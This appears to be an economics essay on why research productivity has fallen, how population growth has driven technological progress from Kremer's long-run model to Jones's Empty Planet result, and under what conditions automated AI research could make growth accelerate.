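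Dividing research spending by graduate pay should partly correct for differences in researchers' ability, but the correction fails if hiring more researchers raises the price of talent. Suppose 100 researchers each have an ability of 10 and earn $60,000, or $6,000 per unit of ability. To attract another 100 people with an ability of 5, who could earn $50,000 elsewhere, laboratories have to pay $10,000 per unit. At that rate, the original researchers earn $100,000 each. Spending rises 2.5-fold, from $6 million to $15 million, but total ability rises only 1.5-fold.

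A decline in researchers' average talent can explain only part of the fall in research productivity. The US population grew about 2.3-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the number of highly talented people should have grown at least that much. Even if every researcher beyond that increase, or nine out of ten modern researchers, had contributed nothing, effective research effort would have risen 2.3-fold while TFP growth fell by a factor of 1.8. Research productivity would still have fallen about fourfold.

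Ekerdt and Wu call the effect transitional because research can't absorb a growing share of the workforce forever, and average ability should stop falling once that share stops rising. If they are right, the historical data make the permanent part of the problem look worse than it is. A given increase in *able* researchers would then produce more growth than Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β implies.

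Companies may also direct more of their research at protecting what they already sell. In *Patents to Products*, Argente, Baslandze and colleagues matched patents to consumer goods. They found that market leaders relied more on patents than smaller rivals did but introduced new products at a lower rate. The leaders' patents were associated with higher sales than new products could explain, and with fewer new products from competitors. In the researchers' model, a patent is worth most to a large firm because it protects a large existing market.

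Defensive patents could produce much of what Fort and colleagues found. Companies would obtain more patents per research dollar, and those patents would raise their sales, but the economy would gain little. Fort and colleagues guard against this partly by ignoring a firm's citations of its own patents. But the evidence on defensive patenting comes from only one sector, consumer goods, and leading firms' behaviour at one point in time doesn't show that defensive research has become more common.

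### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Better ideas are rarer | Technical progress per researcher falls even where users adopt every improvement | More researchers or better research tools |
| Inventors have more to learn | Output per inventor recovers when training or teamwork becomes easier | Faster training and easier access to specialist knowledge |
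| Markets reward better firms less | Growth rises after barriers to competition fall, with no change in research | Stronger competition and faster adoption |
| Added researchers are less able | Research productivity stops falling once research's share of the workforce levels off | Recruiting talented people who now work elsewhere |
| Research has become defensive | Leaders' patents increasingly reduce rivals' products without adding new ones | Changes to patent law and competition policy |

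Productivity data are too imperfect to settle the matter. Fort and colleagues count only sales by American establishments, although many companies now design products in the United States and make them abroad. Some also book their profits abroad. These companies' research may therefore be more useful than it appears from their American sales.

The explanation with the best evidence over the whole period since the 1930s is that discoveries have become harder to make. It can account for both the early fall in research productivity and the record of computer chips. Selection probably makes that fall look steeper than it would if all researchers were equally able. The patent results are strong evidence that American firms have not simply run out of things to invent. Weaker competition may explain part of the slow growth since 2000.

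The remedy depends on these proportions. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, faster growth requires more or better researchers. If the obstacle is that good firms can't expand and others can't catch up, extra researchers would mostly produce more patents.

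## What population growth has contributed, and what happens without it

In the long run, the number of researchers depends on the number of people. Many people can use the same idea at the same time, so the additional ideas from a larger population can make each person better off. If two isolated islands each produce ten useful inventions a year and then start to exchange ideas, each gains up to twenty a year, although nobody has become more inventive.

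The population that matters for technological progress is everyone who adds to the shared stock of ideas, not just the people of one country. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer because Belgians had the skills and institutions to use inventions from everywhere. Comparing the growth of large and small countries today is therefore a weak test of whether more people lead to more progress.

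### When technology feeds back into research

Better technology can increase the number of researchers, for example by feeding more people. Suppose research effort S is proportional to A^m, so that doubling the level of technology multiplies research effort by 2^m. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λm − β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λm), because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because percentage gains have become harder. The outcome depends on which effect is larger:

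- If λm is greater than β, growth accelerates and the path is hyperbolic.
- If λm equals β, growth is exponential.
- If λm is less than β, percentage growth slows down.

For example, if λ = 1 and β = 3, growth doubles with every doubling of technology when m = 4, stays constant when m = 3, and halves when m = 2. If technology has no effect on the number of researchers, m = 0 and growth slows whenever β is positive.

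### A million years of population growth

Kremer argued that for most of history this feedback was strong enough to make growth accelerate. He relied on Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows to the limit of what the land can support. A better plough raises income per person for a while, so more children survive. The extra people crowd the land until income per person falls back to where it started, so the plough's lasting effect is a larger population.

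If land receives a third of income, income per person is proportional to technology, A, divided by the cube root of population. For income to stay at subsistence, population must then rise with the cube of A, so doubling A supports eight times as many people. If a constant share of people invent things, m is 3.

In Kremer's simplest version, λ = 1 and β = 0, so the growth rates of technology and population are both proportional to the size of the population. The table shows some of the estimates he used to test this, with growth measured from each date to the next in his data. If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would be constant.

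| Date | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Percentage points of growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41 |

Between the first date in Kremer's data and 1960, population rose about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold. Across all 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth 0.52 percentage points higher, and population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates.

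The formula fits less well before modern times. At 0.52 points per billion, population should have grown by about 0.01% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and by 0.14% a year between AD 1 and 1600. The actual rates were 0.037% and 0.073%. Growth did speed up, but it was more than three times as fast as the formula implies in the earlier period and only about half as fast in the later one. Kremer attributes some of the later shortfall to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

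The pattern could also have arisen without any effect of population on invention, if technology sped up its own growth. Kremer uses modern data to argue against this. To reproduce the historical acceleration with λ = 0, β would have to be about −3, so a doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

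### Doomsday, 2026

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, all electrical engineers, noticed the acceleration before Kremer did. In 1960 they fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. Their formula put population at roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, and they announced, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

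The formula gives about 2.7 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, but 26 billion for 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion. Population growth peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to less than 1%, mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

Kremer's full model includes this change. People can multiply only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, population can't keep up and income per person starts to rise. Extra income means more surviving children when incomes are low, but it tends to mean fewer when incomes are high, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child. In the feedback condition, m fell from about 3 to around zero, or perhaps below. It could rise again only if technology increased research effort in some other way, such as through machines that do research.

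Later writers fitted curves to total world output instead of population. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of output as a series of periods of exponential growth, dominated first by hunting, then farming, then industry, with output growing about a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbola with random shocks to output since 10,000 BC. His median estimate was that output would become infinite in 2047, although growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted.

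These fits add less evidence than their long time spans suggest, because there are no records of world output from the Stone Age. Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred income per person before modern statistics from the rate of population growth. De Long took most of his population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's atlas of population history, which Kremer also used. So the output series partly repeats the pattern in the population series. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane has argued that many of the atlas's older figures are little better than guesses.

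Kremer had argued that random errors in the data should hide the pattern rather than create it. If historians underestimate population at one date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly. He also got similar results from other published estimates. These arguments address random error well but shared assumptions less well, since historians who lack records may all fill the gaps with the same kind of smooth curve.

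### Regions cut off from each other

Kremer's most original evidence comes from geography. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If ideas come from people, the larger regions should have advanced faster because they could hold more people. The table compares population density around 1500 with the predictions of his model, which he set to match the Old World.

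| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The level of technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into the right order at random.

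That is suggestive, but there are only a few cases, and they differ in more than size. For instance, people had lived in the Old World far longer than in the Americas and had more kinds of animals to domesticate. The numbers also fit less well than the ranking. The model puts density in the Americas at less than a sixth of Kremer's estimate, which is itself on the low side. It matches the Old World only if population growth rises by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the rate he found in the population data.

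### How Kremer's result fits with modern estimates of β

Kremer's account is hard to reconcile with the finding that β is about 3 for the modern American economy. With m = 3, the population growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power λ − β/3. Kremer's estimates of this power ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, but with λ = 1 and β = 3 it would be zero, and the growth rate would have stayed constant instead of rising with population.

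He suggested λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which fit both the historical record and modern technology growth of 2% a year. A λ above 1 means that researchers make each other more productive, perhaps by meeting in cities. But he calibrated these values to population growth of 1% a year, and research effort has grown by 4.3% a year. Calibrating to that rate instead would require a much higher β.

If only a tenth of income went to land, and people built more tools and buildings as their numbers grew, m would be 10 and growth would accelerate even at β = 3. But a tenth seems too low for societies that lived by farming. Ideas may instead have been easier to find in the past, or something other than population may have sped up invention.

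Better institutions may also explain part of the rise in invention. Charles Jones simulated growth since 25,000 BC in a model where invention also depends on how well society rewards it. In the simulation, the number of new ideas per year rose about 110,000-fold by the twentieth century. A larger population accounted for a factor of 108, the help of earlier discoveries for a factor of 4, and better rewards for inventors for a factor of 245. The last factor is mostly inferred from what the other two left unexplained, but it suggests that population growth explains only part of the increase, even in a theory built around it.

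### What drove modern American growth

Direct measurements of schooling and research exist for recent decades, and Charles Jones (2002) used them in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* to ask why American growth had been so steady. In theories like his, steady growth normally means that an economy has settled at its long-run rate, but schooling and research were both still rising. The share of American adults who had finished high school rose from less than a quarter in 1940 to more than 80% by 1993. The share of workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over 0.75%.

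Either change should raise growth for a while. Jones concluded that a long series of such temporary boosts had kept growth constant at a higher rate than the economy could sustain. These boosts accounted for more than 80% of growth between 1950 and 1993, and world population growth accounted for less than 20%.

In his 2022 review, Jones made a simpler estimate for the period since the 1950s, when income per person grew by about 2% a year.

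| Source of growth | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

The last two rows depend on how much a larger research workforce eventually raises income. Jones assumes that 1% more researchers raise it by a third of 1%. With the labour force growing by 1% a year, population growth then contributes about 0.3 points. He puts the total contribution from new ideas at 1 point and attributes the rest of it to the rising research share. If 1% more researchers raised income by half of 1% instead, population growth would contribute 0.5 points. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), John Fernald and Jones estimated that 1% more researchers raise income by 0.38%, by dividing 1.61% growth in technology by 4.2% growth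 in research.

Some other entries are also rough estimates. The 0.3 points for talent come from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. White men made up 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60% in 2010, according to Jones's lecture slides. But research on manufacturing found that the allocation of resources had worsened over time, and Jones acknowledges that his figure is very uncertain.

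All the entries except population growth have an upper limit. People can't spend their whole lives in school, and the share of young Americans who finish high school or college has barely risen since the 1990s. The share of people who work and the share of workers who do research can't exceed 100%. If every share stopped rising and population kept growing at 1%, Jones's long-run growth rate would be about 0.3% a year.

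This claim concerns the very long run, and the research share is still far below its ceiling. If 1% of workers do research and that share grows by 2% a year, it takes about 80 years to reach 5%. World research employment grew by 3.0% a year between 2003 and 2018, almost as fast as in the previous twelve years. Even if the share stopped rising immediately, growth would fall slowly. At β = 3, the contribution of new ideas would eventually fall from 1 percentage point to a third of a point, but it would take about 29 years to fall to two-thirds. But if added researchers are less able, as Ekerdt and Wu argue, the share could rise for decades while contributing less and less to growth.

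### A shrinking population

Even 0.3% a year requires population to keep growing, and it may stop. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) notes that women in rich countries have about 1.7 children on average, while a stable population needs slightly more than two. He asks what happens to technology if fertility worldwide falls to similar levels.

Suppose the number of researchers falls by 1% a year for ever. The first year brings one unit of research, the next 0.99 units, then 0.98, and so on. Added up over all future time, that comes to only 100 units, as much research as a constant workforce would do in a century. With λ = 1, technology therefore never gets beyond the level that a constant workforce would reach in 100 years. Jones's formula for the final level is

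A0 × (1 + β × g0 / (λ × η))^(1/β)

where A0 is technology today, g0 its current growth rate and η the rate at which population falls. The table shows the final level as a multiple of today's, with λ = 1 and technology initially growing by 1% a year.

| Population falls each year by | Final level at β = 3 | Final level at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.6 |

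Jones calls this the Empty Planet result: living standards level off while the population slowly vanishes. The result holds even at β = 0. A shrinking population is a much bigger problem than a small one, because a constant number of researchers keeps improving technology indefinitely.

In Jones's model, governments can prevent this if they encourage larger families early enough, and both population and income then grow for ever. If they wait too long, even the best possible policy leads to the Empty Planet.

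He considers several ways this might be avoided. Sharing the existing machines and buildings among fewer people could make each person richer, but only if population falls faster than capital wears out. Capital loses at least 3% to 5% of its value a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1%. Groups with large families could also come to make up most of the population. Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, for example, have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. This would take generations, and the children would have to share their parents' preference for large families. Progress could also hold up for longer if more people move to cities and city dwellers invent more.

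His model may be too optimistic because it assumes that people never forget an idea. Kremer notes that Tasmanians once made bone tools and then lost the skill. Modern knowledge is stored in books and databases, but a small population might still struggle to keep enough specialists to use all of it.

### How soon population could fall

Under the United Nations' 2024 projections, world population rises from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to about 10.2 billion by 2100. Growth to that peak averages about 0.4% a year, which on Jones's assumptions adds 0.13 percentage points a year to income growth, less than half of what population growth contributed after 1950. In a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, Jones (2023) says that slowing population growth reinforces his expectation of slower economic growth.

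Population trends also differ widely between countries. The UN expects China, which has one of the largest research workforces, to lose more than half its population by 2100. World population could peak sooner than the UN projects, because the UN assumes that birth rates in the lowest-fertility countries will recover a little. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, at the University of Washington, projected in 2020 that world population would peak at 9.7 billion in 2064.

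In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that population will most likely decline for a long time after it peaks, and that this would slow progress. They point out that countries where lifetime births have fallen well below two per woman have not returned to replacement level. That record covers only a few decades, and Jones cites research suggesting that birth rates could recover as women's status improves.

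### Untapped talent and the critics

Many people who could do research never get the chance. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Europe and Japan combined, but for most of the twentieth century few Chinese or Indians could work at the frontier of science. Women made up 3% of inventors in 1976 and 12% in 2016. Jones estimates that bringing these missing researchers into the field could multiply the world's research effort by three to seven. Incomes would eventually be 40% to 90% higher, which could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to growth for a century.

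That would roughly replace the contribution of population growth since 1950, but it could happen only once. In the example where population falls by 1% a year and β is 3, technology would still level off if the number of researchers tripled today, but at about 2.2 times its current level instead of 1.6 times.

Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development expects a milder slowdown. *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny, 2023) argues that as technology advances, the number of people matters less and their education matters more. A medieval farmer who knew horses and leather might have invented the stirrup, but designing a Covid-19 vaccine took doctoral training. Kenny thinks the benefits of extra education are now diminishing too, so he expects progress to slow but not stop. He says a world of ten billion people living well while technology advances slowly would be "no reason to panic".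 His main remedy is to give far more people the opportunity to innovate.

The economist Holger Strulik argued in 2024 that growth can continue in a shrinking population if education improves people's skills fast enough. Jones doubts that skills can improve that fast. Researchers with twenty years of schooling are more productive than those with ten, but the next generation can't study for forty. For skills to grow exponentially, children whose parents know twice as much would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and he sees essentially no evidence that they do.

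The additive growth that Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found raises a more basic objection. Growth may be additive because extra researchers add almost nothing, in which case a fall in their number would do little harm. A clear test would require research effort to fall for a long time, which has not happened since records began. Birth rates will not provide that test soon, because most children born in 2026 who become researchers will not start work until around 2050.

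## When automated research would produce acceleration

In Charles Jones's theory, growth slows because the number of human researchers can't grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. Raising and training a researcher takes about 25 years, whereas a program can be copied in minutes and each copy needs only a computer. If AI systems could do researchers' work, the research workforce might grow far faster than any human population.

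The long fall in research productivity does not rule out acceleration from automated research, because growth still accelerates if the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty of research. Chip research had to grow 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. If programs had done all the research, and the number each chip could run had risen in proportion to its transistors, the research workforce would have grown far more than 18-fold.

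In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed a model in which machines take over the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord (2026) describes this model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and points out that it ignores the rising difficulty of chip research and the time it takes to build new chips.

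### Copies on fixed hardware

Recent work concentrates on AI software, because programmers can improve software without building a factory. Let A be the efficiency of that software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can run. If a better program needs half as much computing, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues compare such gains to owning more computers.

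Doubling A therefore doubles the number of researchers, so m = 1 in the feedback condition. If AI does all the research, the condition reduces to

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

and growth accelerates when λ/β is above one. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Above one, each doubling of research more than pays for the next.

With λ = 1, past data imply a ratio of about one third for the whole American economy (β ≈ 3) and about five for the number of transistors on a chip (β ≈ 0.2). Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. At the economy's ratio, the second doubling takes four years and the third takes sixteen. At the chip ratio, the second doubling takes seven months, and efficiency in the formula becomes infinite after about 2.4 years.

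Neither ratio transfers directly to AI research. A 1% rise in total factor productivity (TFP) does not let a computer run 1% more researchers. The chip ratio depends on how progress is measured, and would be only about 2.5 if the measure were transistor width. Chipmakers also built increasingly expensive factories. In both cases, research effort included laboratories and equipment, whereas extra copies of a program would add only labour. Copies of one program may also duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ.

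Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the ratio λ/β from software itself. If growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so they don't need to know λ and β separately. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

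| Estimate | Type of software | λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

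Most of the ranges include values above and below one. Estimates that measure research effort by staff numbers may also be too high, because laboratories were buying more computing for experiments at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for the added computing. It assumes that staff, computing for experiments and software efficiency each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of about one.

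### Tasks that still need people

The λ/β test assumes that AI does all the research. In a paper first circulated in 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the case where AI does only part of it. They found that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks can limit growth, however good machines become at the rest.

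Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 100 people, and each finding takes one hour of programming and one hour of deciding what to test. The staff split their time equally and produce 50 findings an hour. If AI then does the programming instantly, all 100 people can decide what to test, and output rises to 100 findings an hour. Better programming software can't raise output further, because each finding still takes an hour of deciding what to test.

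This example assumes that the two tasks can't replace each other at all. In practice, a laboratory with cheap programming might test every option instead of choosing carefully. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or above, enough of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. Between 0 and 1, unlimited machine labour can raise research output to at most

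(1 − share of tasks that AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the same people would produce without AI. The table gives this ceiling, using the formula in Tadepalli's model.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

A ceiling of 134,000 would hardly limit research in practice. But if AI's share of tasks stays fixed, research effort eventually stops growing, and progress slows as long as β is positive. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, taken from a growth model by the research group Epoch AI. Such values mostly come from data on labour and capital across whole economies, so they are weak evidence about a laboratory.

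Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of these "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. In a comparison quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones notes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the person sitting at it is not 100 million times more productive.

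The comparison shows that enormous progress in one input can leave growth almost unchanged. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly every task, because even with computers, people still did most tasks in those decades.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Within a given task, machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers did. Most of the benefit of automation therefore came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

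In their model, automation and new ideas each produce more of the other, so growth accelerates for at least the next fifty years. If AI continues the pattern of past automation in business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry did, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

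These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks companies had automated in which years, a measurement they call "heroic". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026), written before the latest version of their paper appeared, cites Jones and Tonetti's forecasts that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take bottlenecks. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, and past automation may not be a good guide to that.

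### Experiments, hardware and data

Even if AI systems could do every research task without people, they would still have to test their ideas. With fixed hardware, doubling the number of AI researchers would halve the computing available to each for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its products.

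The effect on the feedback condition could be large. Suppose labour has a weight of one third in research effort and experiments have a weight of two thirds. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only 26%, so m falls from 1 to a third. Acceleration would then require λ/β above three, and nearly all the estimates from software are lower than that.

However, better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If it halves that amount, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same hardware, and m goes back to 1. The outcome depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If ideas have to be tested at the scale of the largest models, and laboratories keep making those models as large as their hardware allows, better software doesn't let them run more experiments.

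Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing for experiments, but their estimates ranged from almost no substitution to easy substitution. Historical data can't easily settle the question because laboratories expanded their staff and computing together.

Some software improvements also work only on larger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model training between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, 2,700-fold of this came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only about 2.6-fold came from other changes. If hardware stopped growing, progress from scale-dependent changes might soon stop too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, less pessimistically, that researchers looked for methods suited to larger computers because they expected to have them, and that they might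 have looked for different methods if hardware had been fixed.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists data, alongside computing for experiments, as something that could slow the loop. AI systems can produce some of their own training data, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. That is much harder for tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

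### When output pays for more hardware

Holding hardware fixed also leaves out a reason to expect acceleration, which is that companies can use income from AI to buy more computers. Davidson made the broader case for explosive growth in 2021, and Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed it in 2023. If AI and robots can replace people in nearly all work, they can also build more AI and robots. A larger machine workforce then makes more discoveries, which help it expand faster.

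This loop can produce acceleration even when λ/β is only a third. Suppose the machine workforce grows by 9% a year. In the long run, technology grows by about 3% a year and doubles in 23 years. If the better technology lets the same machines build twice as many new ones, the workforce can grow by 18% a year and technology by 6%. As the loop repeats, growth keeps accelerating even though research gets harder.

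The process resembles Kremer's account of early population growth, with machines in place of people. Land and minerals could limit it in the same way. At β = 3, growth accelerates if a tenth of income goes to the owners of these fixed resources, but slows if half does. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

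Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors extended the theory in 2026 to networks in which progress in one field helps others. Several feedback loops that are each too weak to cause acceleration can cause it together. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues present, growth accelerates when the combined strength of the loops is above one. For instance, the loop in which better AI improves its own software might have a strength of 0.6. The loop in which AI revenue pays for more training computing and data might add 0.3, and the one in which it pays for more research computing might add 0.2. The total is 1.1, so growth would accelerate. Loops that pass through the wider economy would take longer to have an effect, because someone has to earn the revenue and build the data centres.

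Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, summarise another result of the network model, that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The ceilings in the earlier table help to explain why. People are always a bottleneck, but the ceiling rises as AI's share of tasks grows. Even at σ = 0, it rises from 10 to 100 when that share goes from 90% to 99%, and to 1,000 at 99.9%.

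In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, when AI helps every company innovate faster, each new product earns money for a shorter time before a rival replaces it. Once AI does a large enough share of research tasks, companies may therefore prefer small, safe improvements to ambitious ones, which slows the growth of knowledge in some of their simulations.

### More machine researchers and more capable ones

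If automated research is measured by counting copies of an AI, a crowd of weak researchers counts as much as one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI gets from a given amount of computing on tasks it can already do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

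He finds that acceleration on fixed hardware requires both AI's capability and its efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, with less computing for each. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough computers to do the work of 300 more. However many tasks AI learns to do, the laboratory can't produce more than 400 researchers' worth of work until the software becomes more efficient.

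Both conditions compare progress with the growth of research effort:

efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

Automated research would produce acceleration only if both returns are above one. The efficiency return is λ/β, the same ratio used in the earlier test. Tadepalli estimates that, with continuous compounding, efficiency grew by 92% a year and research staff by 86%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 1.07.

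Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the capability return indirectly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling removes about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

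He then varied the inputs across the range of published evidence. Both returns were above one in 49% of 200,000 simulations. In another 37%, only efficiency improved too slowly. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He considers the finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle to be firmer, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

The capability estimate is probably less reliable than it looks. METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, so they provide little evidence about research problems that take months. If long problems make up more of research than the formula implies, each doubling automates less of the remaining work. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for this effect, and with σ = 0, the capability return drops to about 0.54.

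Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing for experiments, so both conditions could hold without an explosion. But the model could underestimate acceleration, because an AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, even though good choices might make all the other research more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better AI system raises research effort, without modelling individual tasks. Doubling software efficiency raises a system's score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities by about 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles that effort, which is enough to sustain growth when λ/β is one. Their rough estimate for recent systems is lower, at 9% per point.

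### A burst, faster growth or a singularity

Automated research could speed up progress without starting an explosion. Suppose human researchers double the efficiency of AI software every year until AI takes over and immediately multiplies research effort tenfold. After that, effort grows only because better software lets the same hardware run more copies of the AI. With λ = 1 and no other limits, further gains would take the following times.

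| λ/β | Time to a tenfold gain | Time to a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 7 years | 7 million years |
| 0.8 | 5.4 months | 5.2 years |
| 1 | 4.0 months | 16 months |
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 1.8 months | 2.2 months |

At the old pace, a tenfold gain in software efficiency would take 3.3 years and a 10,000-fold gain about 13. At a ratio of 0.8, automation causes only a temporary burst, because growth slows from the start and eventually returns to its old rate, but by then software is 10,000 times as efficient. A ratio slightly below one could therefore still bring enormous change, and during the first tenfold gain it would be hard to distinguish from a ratio slightly above one. At a ratio of one third, the burst ends once efficiency has roughly tripled.

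A burst can also end because AI improves only part of the process. If a program splits its time equally between two steps, making one step instantaneous only doubles its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts because AI is likely to help more with some parts of software than with others. Some parts are also close to a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

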